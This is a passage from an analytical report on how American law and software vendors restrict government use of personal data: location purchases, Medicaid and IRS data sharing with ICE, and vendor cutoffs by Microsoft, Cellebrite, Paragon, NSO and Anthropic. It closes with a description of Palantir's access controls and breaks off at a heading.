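American constitutional law focuses much more on how the government gets a record than on what it does with the record afterwards. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a search usually needs a warrant. But under the third-party doctrine, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the phone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

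*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. The FBI suspected Timothy Carpenter of a series of robberies and obtained records from his phone companies that placed his phone at 12,898 points over 127 days, about 101 a day. The FBI used a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The justices held, five to four, that getting seven days or more of such records is a search, even though a company holds them. The majority reasoned that carrying a phone is hardly optional and that the phone logs its location without its owner doing anything. They called the decision narrow and left the older cases in place.

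In *Carpenter* the government compelled a company to hand over records. Many phone apps collect location data and pass it to advertisers and data brokers, who sell it to anyone. In a January 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercially available data.

The justices decided *Carpenter* on how much location records reveal about a person's life. A month of someone's movements reveals as much when the police buy the records as when they subpoena them, and few people who install a weather app mean to give the police information. The government's argument for buying the data still has some merit, because nobody is forced to hand anything over and it looks odd to forbid the police to buy what a marketing company can buy.

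A 1986 statute leaves a similar gap. It bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but lets them give many of the same records to private buyers. The statute does not cover most brokers. A record that a phone company could not sell to ICE may therefore reach ICE through a broker.

Agencies' internal rules have not made up for gaps in the law. In September 2023, Homeland Security's inspector general found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had all broken privacy policies in using purchased phone-location data. ICE bought tools with such data again in 2025, from the contractor Penlink. The FTC took action against several companies that traded in location data in 2024. One was Gravy Analytics, whose subsidiary Venntel had sold data to federal agencies, but the FTC's order against it made exceptions for national security and law enforcement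 uses.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required a court order for such purchases. The House of Representatives passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, over the Biden administration's opposition, but it died when that Congress ended without a Senate vote. Montana passed the first state law of this kind in 2025. It applies to Montana's own agencies and does not stop ICE from buying data about people there.

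### Location searches and plate readers

In 2021 a federal appeals court extended *Carpenter* to aerial surveillance. It held, by eight votes to seven, that Baltimore's aerial photographs of the whole city amounted to a search because police could use them to reconstruct people's movements over weeks. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Chatrie v. United States*, about a warrant ordering Google to list the phones near a bank robbery. Like *Carpenter*, that case involves data the police demanded from a company, not data they bought.

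Courts have mostly allowed plate readers. In 2020 Massachusetts's highest court held that four cameras on two bridges to Cape Cod were too few for their use to count as a search, but said that using enough cameras in enough places could be a search. Two Virginia residents later sued over the roughly 170 Flock cameras in Norfolk. The cameras had recorded one plaintiff's car 526 times in about four and a half months. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for the city, finding that the network could not yet track all of a person's movements.

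That is about four sightings a day, compared with 101 location points a day in Carpenter's case. The comparison favors Norfolk, but testing one network at a time doesn't account for a platform's ability to combine plate reads with phone locations and home addresses. The German judges asked what a law allows the police to learn from the combined data, while American judges have usually asked whether using a single source amounts to a search.

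### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main American law on federal agencies' use of their own files. An agency may not disclose a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent. The Act has over a dozen exceptions to this rule, which otherwise resembles purpose limitation.

The Privacy Act's widest exception is for a "routine use". An agency may share records for any use compatible with the purpose for which it collected them, provided it has published a notice of that use. The 2017 FALCON notice, which listed the sources in ICE's search system, was issued under this Act. The agency decides which uses are compatible, though its decision can be challenged in court. Another exception lets an agency answer a written request from a law enforcement agency that specifies the records it wants and the activity they are for. Agencies can also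 exempt many law enforcement files from parts of the Act, including a person's right to see them.

The Privacy Act generally protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, not people on student visas or without legal status, although a 2015 law extended some rights to citizens of certain allied countries. In a database of possible deportees, the Act therefore mostly protects people listed by mistake.

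Congress added rules on computer matching in 1988. Agencies that compare two databases to check who qualifies for a benefit must sign a written agreement, publish a notice and independently verify a match before cutting off anyone's benefits. This helps keep families from losing food aid over a false match. The rules cover only matching for benefits, debts and federal payrolls. They don't apply when an agency matches health records with immigration files solely to find people to deport, even though a false match can lead to someone being detained.

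People who sue under the Act can win damages only if the violation was intentional or willful. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that they must also show a financial loss; fear and humiliation are not enough. The Act gives judges little power to order an agency to stop sharing data, so plaintiffs usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids agencies to act unlawfully or without adequate reasons.

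The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it buys or builds a system that handles identifiable information. The assessment explains what information the system collects, why, and who will see it. The law does not let members of the public sue to enforce this requirement, and a federal appeals court rejected one group's attempt to do so in 2019. An agency that publishes no assessment, as with ELITE, may therefore face no legal penalty.

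In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another, within the limits of the law. Two of the largest transfers that followed illustrate those limits.

### Medicaid addresses

Medicaid covers nearly 80 million people. Most immigrants without legal status cannot enroll in full, but it pays for their emergency treatment, and some states cover them with their own money. Their details end up in the same federal files as other patients' details. In 2013, ICE promised not to use health coverage applications for civil immigration enforcement.

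In June 2025 the federal health department gave Homeland Security Medicaid data from several states, including California, Illinois and Washington. An agreement in July let ICE search enrollees' records nationwide to find people's identities and locations. Twenty states sued. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria, in San Francisco, barred ICE from using the suing states' data for immigration enforcement. He objected that the agencies had not given proper reasons for dropping a long-standing policy that patients relied on, but he did not think such sharing was always illegal.

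After the agencies wrote down their reasons, Chhabria ruled on December 29, 2025 that they could share basic information, such as addresses, phone numbers and birth dates, about people in the country unlawfully. He relied on an immigration statute that requires federal agencies to provide information from their records on the identity and location of noncitizens. He kept the block on medical information and on data about citizens and lawful residents, because the agencies had not made clear what else they wanted or why.

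His order covered the states that sued, so patients elsewhere did not get the same protection. People are also harder to separate by legal status in a household than in a spreadsheet, because a patient without legal status may share an address with a child who is a citizen, and an officer who goes there will meet both.

### Tax addresses

Tax records have much stronger protection. Congress made returns confidential in 1976 after the Nixon administration's abuses, and an employee who willfully discloses one commits a felony. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may give other agencies certain information for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax, but the request must include the taxpayer's name and address and explain why the information is relevant.

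On April 7, 2025, the IRS and Homeland Security signed an agreement to use this exception. Being in the country unlawfully is usually a civil matter, so the agreement relied on the crime of willfully staying after a final order of removal. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000.

Courts disagreed about the result:

- Judge Dabney Friedrich, in Washington, declined to block the agreement in May 2025, because on paper it followed the statute. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in February 2026.
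- Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in the same courthouse, looked at what the IRS had actually done and suspended its sharing policy in November 2025. The government appealed.
- Judge Indira Talwani, in Boston, ordered ICE in February 2026 not to use the data it had received.

Later that February, Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, in roughly nine-tenths of the disclosures, by giving ICE an address without confirming that ICE had supplied one. Having to supply an address before receiving one forces the requesting agency to know whom it is asking about. Otherwise, a request for a name shared by eight strangers, as in the earlier matching example, could return the wrong person's home address.

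The rulings on the agreement and on the disclosures are compatible because an agreement can comply with a statute that officials then ignore. The Medicaid and tax cases came out differently mainly because Congress had written different rules. An agency needed a lawful aim and a good explanation to obtain health data, whereas tax data required a proper request for each person, and judges could count how often the agency failed to make one.

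### What sanctuary laws can reach

Sanctuary laws limit how far state and local officials help with immigration enforcement. They may forbid police to ask about immigration status, hold people for ICE or share release dates. States can pass them because the Supreme Court has held, most clearly in *Printz v. United States* (1997), that the federal government cannot order state officials to carry out a federal program. A federal statute forbids restrictions on sharing a person's immigration status with ICE, but in 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of California's sanctuary law and found that the statute did not cover home addresses or release dates.

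A state can give orders to its own police and sheriffs, but it cannot regulate the federal government. A sanctuary law can therefore stop a sheriff from telling ICE when someone will leave jail, but it cannot stop ICE from buying the booking record from LexisNexis, which owns a company that collects these records from jails around the country. American Dragnet, a Georgetown study of ICE contracts, found that ICE could also locate three in four American adults through utility records it got from a commercial database.

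Sanctuary laws still have some effect, because purchased records may be older or less complete than what a jail would report by phone, and ICE has to pay for them. But a sanctuary law that binds only the police doesn't stop data from coming through other state agencies, contractors or brokers. A state can forbid its agencies and their contractors to pass data on, and Illinois relied on such a law when it ended CBP's access to the state's plate-reader data. California's Delete Act requires data brokers to honor a single deletion request that a resident sends to all of them at once, though it exempts public records and much credit data.

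### The same search in Hesse and Oregon

The hypothetical apartment complex from the section on immigration enforcement has 300 residents, of whom 90 have had some contact with the immigration system and 15 have final removal orders. An officer outlines the complex on a map and searches the platform for everyone there with an immigration record. The platform uses immigration files, addresses from health programs, a broker's address data and recent license plate reads.

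In Hesse, the search would probably be unlawful under the 2023 standards. It isn't for a named person, it joins data that different bodies collected for different purposes, and it exposes 75 people without removal orders to a visit. That makes it a serious interference, so the police would need an identifiable danger to something like life or the security of the state, and an overstayed visa is not such a danger. Using the health addresses would be unlawful in any case, because police could hardly demand health records to look for visa overstays. A search for one of the 15 by name, in files kept for that purpose, might only have to comply with purpose limitation.

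The comparison is limited because the 2023 judgment was about police preventing crime, and German immigration offices work under other laws. Residents of Germany must also register their address with the local authorities, so an official looking for a registered person has less need to buy that person's address.

In Oregon, an ICE officer needs no warrant to run the same search. The department already has the immigration files, and the broker's data was for sale. The plate reads would raise a problem only if they came close to recording a person's every movement. Because Oregon is among the states that sued over Medicaid, the December 2025 order would let the officer see the addresses only of people unlawfully present. The Privacy Act would protect any citizens and green card holders among the 90, subject to its exceptions. Tax records would be out of reach because the IRS needs each person's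 name and address, which the officer wouldn't get by drawing a line on a map.

American law restricts arrests much more than the data searches that precede them. Officers who arrest someone without a warrant need grounds specific to that person, as the Oregon judge insisted, but by then they have already chosen the building. A German court can review the search power itself, and complainants do not have to prove that the police looked them up, whereas American plaintiffs usually do. That review can be slow. The second complaint in Hesse has been pending for more than two years, and the police there are allowed to use hessenDATA in the meantime.

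## Can a vendor or its government cut off a customer?

A software company can act much faster than a court, because most sellers reserve the right to end a customer's access. Their terms of service, often with a separate acceptable-use policy, list what a customer may not do with the product.

A cutoff restrains a government only if four conditions hold. The vendor must learn of the misuse, have the right to stop service, and be willing to lose the business, and the product must be hard for the customer to replace. These conditions aren't independent, because a vendor that expects to lose money by acting on misuse has little reason to look for it. If they were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time.

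### Microsoft and the intercepted calls

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The system had run since 2022 and captured millions of calls a day, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Intelligence sources told the Guardian that officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

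Microsoft had already investigated once, after employees raised concerns. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It added that it cannot see what customers do on their own servers. But its review had missed the recordings, which were on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands.

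On August 15 Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, and on September 25 it disabled some of Unit 8200's storage and AI services. The unit seems to have already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to sources quoted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions.

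The unit had 50 days between the article and the cutoff. According to leaked documents, the Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, some of which may not have been the unit's. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could copy that much in about 11 days.

According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, neither the company nor its lawyers opened the ministry's files. They relied on Microsoft's business records, such as those showing the ministry's use of storage. The rule against reading customers' files is sensible, since a cloud company that read them on suspicion would endanger the privacy of every hospital and law firm it serves. As a result of the rule, Microsoft confirmed "elements" of the Guardian's report but did not establish what the unit had recorded or what it did with the recordings.

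Most of the business continued. Microsoft still sells software, cloud services and AI translation to the ministry. In May 2026 the head of its Israeli subsidiary left, after headquarters investigated whether the subsidiary had been open about military use. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the ministry has moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google and wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. Microsoft has promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and has opened an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns.

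The cutoff may also have obstructed a legitimate use of Israeli intelligence. American prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan, of taking part in the October 7, 2023 attacks, and their evidence includes six recordings. According to *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, an article on the Orthodox Jewish news site The Yeshiva World, he has asked the court to stop the recordings from being authenticated, and Microsoft's restrictions are reportedly complicating the case.

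### A contract that forbids a cutoff

An article in Lawfare, a site about national security law, argues that companies now hold "kill switches" over state surveillance and have new responsibilities as a result. But a customer can negotiate a contract that forbids the vendor to cut it off. Israel's other large cloud contract, Project Nimbus, is with Google and Amazon. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that The Wire republished, cites leaked documents indicating that the contract bars either company from suspending service as Microsoft did, even if Israel breaks the company's terms. Israeli officials had worried that employees, shareholders or lawsuits in Europe might push the companies to leave.

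Google replied that its terms of service and acceptable-use policy govern the contract and that nothing had changed, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*. Even if those policies forbid a use, the contract can remove the main penalty for it. EFF has asked Google and Amazon to publish an independent human rights assessment of Nimbus and to explain how they enforce their rules.

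### Cellebrite and Serbia

Police run Cellebrite's phone-unlocking kits in their own offices, so the company relies on others to report misuse. In December 2024 Amnesty International published forensic evidence that Serbian authorities had used the kits to unlock journalists' and activists' phones, then installed spyware on some of them. One journalist, Slaviša Milanov, had handed over his phone at a police station after a traffic stop. Serbia's security agency rejected the findings.

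In February 2025 Cellebrite announced that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products. Days later Amnesty documented another case, in which police had unlocked a student protester's phone on December 25, after the first report came out. The cutoff made it harder to install spyware on more phones, but it didn't affect copies already installed, because the spyware was not Cellebrite's.

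Amnesty had shared its evidence with Google, whose engineers traced the attack to flaws in how Android handles USB devices. Fixing those flaws did more than cutting off one customer, because a fix stops every Cellebrite customer, including police with a warrant, from using the flaw on updated phones.

Cellebrite has not acted as firmly everywhere. It said in 2021 that it would stop selling to Russia, but the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported the next year that Russian investigators were still using its equipment. In early 2026 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported signs that authorities in Jordan and Kenya had used Cellebrite's tools on activists' phones. The company did not announce at the time that it was suspending either country.

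### Paragon, Italy and ICE

Paragon, an Israeli spyware company, presented itself as more careful than its competitors. On January 31, 2025, WhatsApp disclosed that someone had targeted about 90 of its users with Paragon's product, Graphite. Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, said he was one of them. Within a week, the Guardian reported that Paragon had ended its contract with Italy because Italy had broken terms that forbid targeting journalists.

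An Italian parliamentary committee concluded in June that the intelligence services had lawfully used Graphite on activists who rescue migrants at sea, but it found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. Paragon said it had offered Italy a way to check his case and ended the contracts when Italy declined, but Italian officials said both sides had agreed to end them. Citizen Lab then confirmed a Graphite attack on the phone of another Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino. The customer keeps a spyware system's logs, so Paragon could suspect misuse but could not identify the user without Italy's help.

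Meanwhile, ICE had signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. The Biden administration paused it within two weeks to check it against a presidential order that limits federal use of commercial spyware, and the Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025. By then an American investment firm had bought Paragon. The company, which had given up a customer over journalists' phones, was now free to work for ICE. A few months later, ICE was photographing observers and their license plates.

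### NSO Group's customer reviews

NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, says it reviews its customers and investigates complaints about them. In a 2021 transparency report, it said it had 60 customers in 40 countries and had disconnected five since 2016, losing more than $100 million in revenue. According to later court documents, it had disconnected ten. NSO does not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it cut off the worst offenders or the smallest accounts.

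Saudi Arabia's case suggests that a cutoff may not last. The New York Times reported that NSO ended its Saudi contract after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, then resumed it the next year with encouragement from the Israeli government. A vendor's government can therefore encourage it to restore a customer as well as to drop one.

WhatsApp also restrained NSO by suing it in 2019 for sending Pegasus through WhatsApp's servers to about 1,400 devices. NSO argued that its customers operated the software. WhatsApp's lawyers, citing testimony from NSO's own staff, replied that a customer only entered a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. Federal judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable in December 2024, and a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025. That October, Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from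 targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed.

The injunction applies regardless of which government is the customer or what NSO thinks of that government. But it blocks only one way into a phone, and customers can still use others.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department was over uses that had not yet happened. In 2025 the company, which makes the Claude AI models, signed an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was already illegal. Some press accounts went further, such as TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, which described the department as wanting the models for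 autonomous weapons and surveillance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the law had not kept up. He wrote that an agency can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. The German judges made a similar point about police software. If Amodei is right, "all lawful purposes" covers much of what most people would call mass surveillance.

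On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude and gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same day, saying it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

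The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also put Palantir at risk, because Palantir had built Claude into products it sells to the government (Gioino, *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, 2026). Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said there was "never a sense" that the Pentagon would use AI for domestic surveillance (Fortune, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense'*, 2026).

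Two courts then reached different results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her order, the department may choose another supplier, but it may not tell other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, or bar military contractors from unrelated business with it, as punishment for refusing terms and criticizing the government (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

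On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The court found "ample support" for the decision, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and by law challenges under one of them go straight to that court. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, takes the court's central point to be that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

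A company can still refuse, but it may lose more than the contract. Anthropic was willing to accept that loss, though a smaller vendor that sells only to the government might not survive the label.

### The cases against the four conditions

The table adds Palantir's work for ICE, where no cutoff has taken place.

| Vendor and customer | Did the vendor learn of misuse? | Could it stop service? | Was it willing to lose the business? | Was the product hard to replace? |
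|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Israeli military | Yes, from journalists | Yes | Yes, for part of it | No, the unit reportedly planned to use Amazon |
| Google and Amazon, Israel | No public finding | Apparently not | Untested | Untested |
| Cellebrite, Serbia | Yes, from Amnesty | Yes | Yes | Somewhat; competitors exist |
| Paragon, Italy | Partly, after WhatsApp's disclosure | Yes | Yes | Somewhat; competitors exist |
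| NSO, various governments | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Somewhat; competitors exist |
| Anthropic, US Defense Department | The dispute was over future use | It could refuse new terms | Yes | No, though the phase-out took months |
| Palantir, ICE | It denies wrongdoing | Terms not public | No sign of it | Yes |

Outsiders supplied the decisive information about Microsoft, Cellebrite and Paragon. Of the companies in the table, Palantir would have the most leverage if it threatened to leave, because ICE considers it so hard to replace. But a vendor is also less willing to drop a customer that depends on it this heavily, because the contract is more valuable.

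### What makes a vendor willing

Employees have sometimes persuaded a company to leave a government program. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of its staff signed a protest letter. The program continued, and Palantir took over much of Google's work.

Employees' complaints prompted Microsoft's first review, which found nothing. The second followed the Guardian's article, which the company said contained "additional and precise allegations". Days after Microsoft announced the second review, staff, former staff and local activists set up a protest camp at its headquarters. A year later they were still asking it to end all its work for the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). EFF, Amnesty and three other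 groups asked Microsoft in May 2026 to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. This evidence suggests that protest had more effect once someone outside the company could say exactly what the customer was doing.

Shareholders have pressed Thomson Reuters over ICE's use of CLEAR. Since 2020, the British Columbia General Employees' Union has filed proposals asking the company to examine its human rights risks. The Thomson family's holding company owns about 70 percent of the shares, so it can defeat any proposal by itself. The proposals still bring publicity, and Thomson Reuters agreed to assess its effect on human rights. But Wilkinson reported that the company accepted a new ICE contract in September 2026.

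Customers can also leave. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract with Flock in 2025 after the state found that the company had given federal agents access to Illinois camera data. Austin, Texas, let its Flock contract lapse that summer. Flock, which earns its revenue from thousands of such towns, paused its pilot programs with federal agencies in August 2025. Losing a customer like North Rhine-Westphalia, which is replacing Palantir with Celonis, matters less to Palantir because the US government pays it much more.

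### Karp's remark about deportations

On November 11, 2026, eight days after Democrats regained Congress in the midterm elections, Politico's Playbook newsletter published an interview with Karp. He said he was happy to hear Trump say something like "Yeah, we kinda went too far", and glad the president was "saying in public now what I've been saying in private". *Palantir rebrands as “progressive”* (Ecarma, 2026) gives the fullest wording. Karp was loosely paraphrasing Trump and agreeing with him, though headlines attributed "went too far" to Karp himself.

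Karp had said something different in public. According to the Latin Times, the New York Times had quoted him as naming immigration among the two issues he cared about and adding, "On those two issues, this president has performed." The timing is another reason for doubt, because Palantir had just hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, as an adviser while congressional investigations loomed, according to Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026). Karp may well have argued for restraint in private, but nobody outside those conversations can check.

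Neither account reports that Palantir changed, paused or gave up any contract. The most recent purchasing records point to more work. Tang reported that ICE had decided only a month earlier to move its visa-vetting records onto Foundry.

Palantir can refuse such work, as it did with ICE's deportation branch until 2025. If Karp meant the remark as a limit on the company, Palantir could refuse the next modification or ask ICE to restore the filter that restricts ELITE's map to people with removal orders.

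### Human rights due diligence

Microsoft, Palantir and many of their critics all cite the same standard, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies must respect human rights, and victims must have access to a remedy. A company's responsibility applies whether or not its government meets its own obligations.

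To meet that responsibility, a company carries out due diligence, which means assessing how its business might harm people, acting on what it finds, tracking whether the action worked and reporting publicly. What it must do about a harm depends on its connection to that harm. A company that causes or contributes to abuse must stop its part in it and help repair the damage. If a customer commits abuse with the company's product and the company did not contribute, the company should use its influence to prevent more. If it has too little influence and cannot gain more, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would itself harm people.

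Whether Microsoft contributed to the surveillance or was only linked to it depends on what its staff knew and did. Renting ordinary storage to an intelligence unit links a company to the surveillance. Helping the unit set up the "customised and segregated" area that the Guardian described, while knowing its purpose, would come closer to contributing. Microsoft says its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know what kind of data the unit meant to store, but that does not show what the engineers who worked with the unit knew.

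No court directly enforces the principles, which are not a treaty. Under them, companies should report on their most serious risks, but a company can do so in general terms, as Microsoft largely did in its final summary. The principles are most useful before a scandal. A vendor that follows them would ask a police force about filters, data sources and arrest policy before signing a contract, while it still has some influence over the answers.

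### What export controls cover

A vendor's government can cut off foreign customers through export controls, which require a license to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. More than 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a common list, which covers equipment for intercepting mobile phones and monitoring internet traffic, and systems that deliver spyware. Israel, home to NSO, Paragon and Cellebrite, runs its own licensing system. After the press exposed abuses of Pegasus in 2021, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries that could buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37.

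In November 2021 the United States put NSO, the company that sells Pegasus, on a trade blacklist, so American companies now need a license to supply it. The blacklist can make Pegasus worse or NSO poorer, but it does not prohibit any government from using Pegasus.

The European Union's 2021 regulation can require a license to export unlisted products that are "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analyzing data from information and telecommunications systems. The exporter needs a license if the national authority warns it that the buyer may intend to use the product for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If the exporter's own due diligence shows that the buyer intends such use, the exporter must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a license.

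That definition includes analyzing data, but an authority would struggle to show that Palantir specially designed Gotham for covert surveillance. Palantir designed it to join records that a customer already holds, and sells similar software to banks and manufacturers. The rules suit devices that intercept calls much better than software that identifies the callers.

Export controls do not cover domestic sales. When ICE buys software from an American company, nobody has to assess whether it might serve internal repression in the United States. The same applies when a German firm sells to a German police force. Celonis, for example, needs no export license to supply North Rhine-Westphalia, but it would have to consider the risk of internal repression if it offered police software outside the European Union.

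Governments can also use their power over vendors for purposes that have little to do with human rights. The Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, which later announced a move to other office software. A government worried about its own data has good reason to prefer a supplier that no foreign government can order to cut off service.

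### Should vendors set limits on elected governments?

Palantir's executives say the company can't cut off a customer, at least over lawful work in democracies. Shyam Sankar, its chief technology officer, said "What ICE is doing was voted on at the ballot box", according to Working Immigrants' *Palantir’s immigration work* (2025). Karp, the chief executive, made a similar argument several years earlier in an interview that Vice's *Palantir's CEO Is Fine With the Horrible Things His Company Does* criticized. He called himself a progressive and said it was not Palantir's responsibility to end its ICE contract.

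The argument against letting suppliers cut off governments over policy disagreements is stronger than critics tend to allow. Voters can remove a president but not a software company's management. If suppliers withdrew whenever they disliked a policy, the company running a government's firearms register could withdraw because it opposed tighter gun laws. Suppliers also often know less than officials about why an agency is doing something. And a firm that can switch off police software during an investigation has a power that no legislature gave it.

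One reply is that winning an election does not make everything a government does lawful. The judge in Oregon found that immigrants would probably prove that ICE's warrantless arrests there were unlawful, even though voters had elected the administration in 2024. Some people under surveillance also cannot vote for the government that is watching them, such as the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded.

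Palantir doesn't follow the argument consistently either. Sankar said in the same conversation that the company stays away from projects without privacy safeguards, and gave Britain's proposed digital identity scheme as an example. That scheme also came from an elected government. A company that declines it accepts that suppliers may use their own judgment, so its dispute with its critics is about where to draw the line.

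A vendor's refusal to sell is much weaker than a veto when the customer has alternatives. The Defense Department lost Claude and signed with OpenAI on the same day, so the elected government still got what it wanted except for its choice of supplier. ICE could not replace Palantir in a day, and a sudden withdrawal would also affect investigators who use the same software to find traffickers. The worry about unaccountable companies therefore applies most strongly where an agency has let itself become dependent on one. The agency could reduce that dependence by keeping other suppliers available.

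The timing of a limit also matters. Anthropic's terms were in its agreement, and the department could have refused them at the start. A company that adds a rule after a customer has come to depend on its product leaves the customer far less choice. Written limits on particular uses, such as searching for people with no removal order, would let officials accept them, negotiate or buy elsewhere. Publishing those limits would let voters see what their government had agreed to.

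## Do controls built into the software prevent misuse?

Software can enforce some limits that an officer could ignore if they existed only in a contract, for example by leaving people with no removal order off the map. Palantir describes many such controls in its public manuals for Foundry, and says in a 2024 white paper that Gotham has the same features in some form. The manuals show which controls a customer can turn on, but public records do not show which ones ICE uses in ELITE.

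### What each control does

A project is a shared space where a team keeps its files, and roles determine who can open it and what they can do there. Roles spread easily because anyone who owns a file can make a colleague an owner too.

Markings are stricter than roles. A marking is a label, such as "health data", and only people with access to that marking can open anything that carries it, whatever their role. According to Palantir's *Markings*, a table inherits the markings of the data it came from, so health addresses stay restricted when an engineer copies them into a new table. Palantir suggests giving each investigation its own marking, so that investigators see only the cases they work on.

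An agency can also filter rows or columns, for instance to show officers in Oregon only the records of people who live there. That protection ends once someone has read the data. Palantir's *Access control propagation* lists several results to which the original filter no longer applies, including files that users export and text that a language model writes from the records. Markings stay attached to data inside the platform, but they no longer restrict access to a spreadsheet once an officer has downloaded and emailed it.

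Purpose-based access ties data to a reason for using it. An officer asks to join a purpose, such as finding people with final removal orders. An administrator approves the request, chooses the data that goes with the purpose and can set a date when access ends. This is the closest the software comes to purpose limitation, but the administrator approves the officer, not each search, so someone admitted to find people with removal orders could use the same address data to find a neighbor.

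A checkpoint is a prompt that interrupts an action, such as an export, until the user gives a reason. Palantir has built checkpoints into more than 60 kinds of action, according to Palantir's *Checkpoints*. According to Palantir's *Configure checkpoints*, administrators can require users to log in again or only to tick a box. If the reason is free text and the administrator sets no rule for its format, the software accepts any answer. Administrators can also let users reuse one of their last five reasons from the past month, and can exempt whole groups. A format rule can require something that looks like a case number, but it cannot check whether the case is related to the search.

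Retention limits delete data after a set period. Palantir says its software can trace a record into the tables built from it and delete it there, and that customers can extend deletion to backups.

The audit log records who did what, when and to which data. New entries are available to the customer within about 15 minutes, according to Palantir's *Audit logs*. The log lets somebody find out about a search afterwards, but it doesn't stop the search.

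| Control | Who sets the rule | Who can change it | Who reads the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Project owners and administrators | Any owner | The customer's administrators, in the audit log |
| Markings | The customer's administrators | People with permission to remove that marking | The customer's administrators, in the audit log |
| Purpose-based access | The customer's administrators | The customer's administrators | The customer's administrators, on a dashboard |
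| Checkpoints | The customer's data governance officers and administrators | Data governance officers and administrators | The same officials; users can see their own reasons |
| Retention limits | Whoever the customer allows to use the deletion tool | The same people | Anyone with access to the tool |
| Audit log | Palantir designs it | Palantir can help a customer remove content for legal reasons | The customer's security staff |

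Palantir leaves nearly all control over these safeguards to the customer. It tells customers in *Monitor audit logs* that "only you can ensure that usage of your platform is appropriate". Palantir's incident team monitors company-hosted systems for security threats, such as a stolen account, but an officer misusing his own account would probably look to that team like any other user.

### How much a reviewer can check

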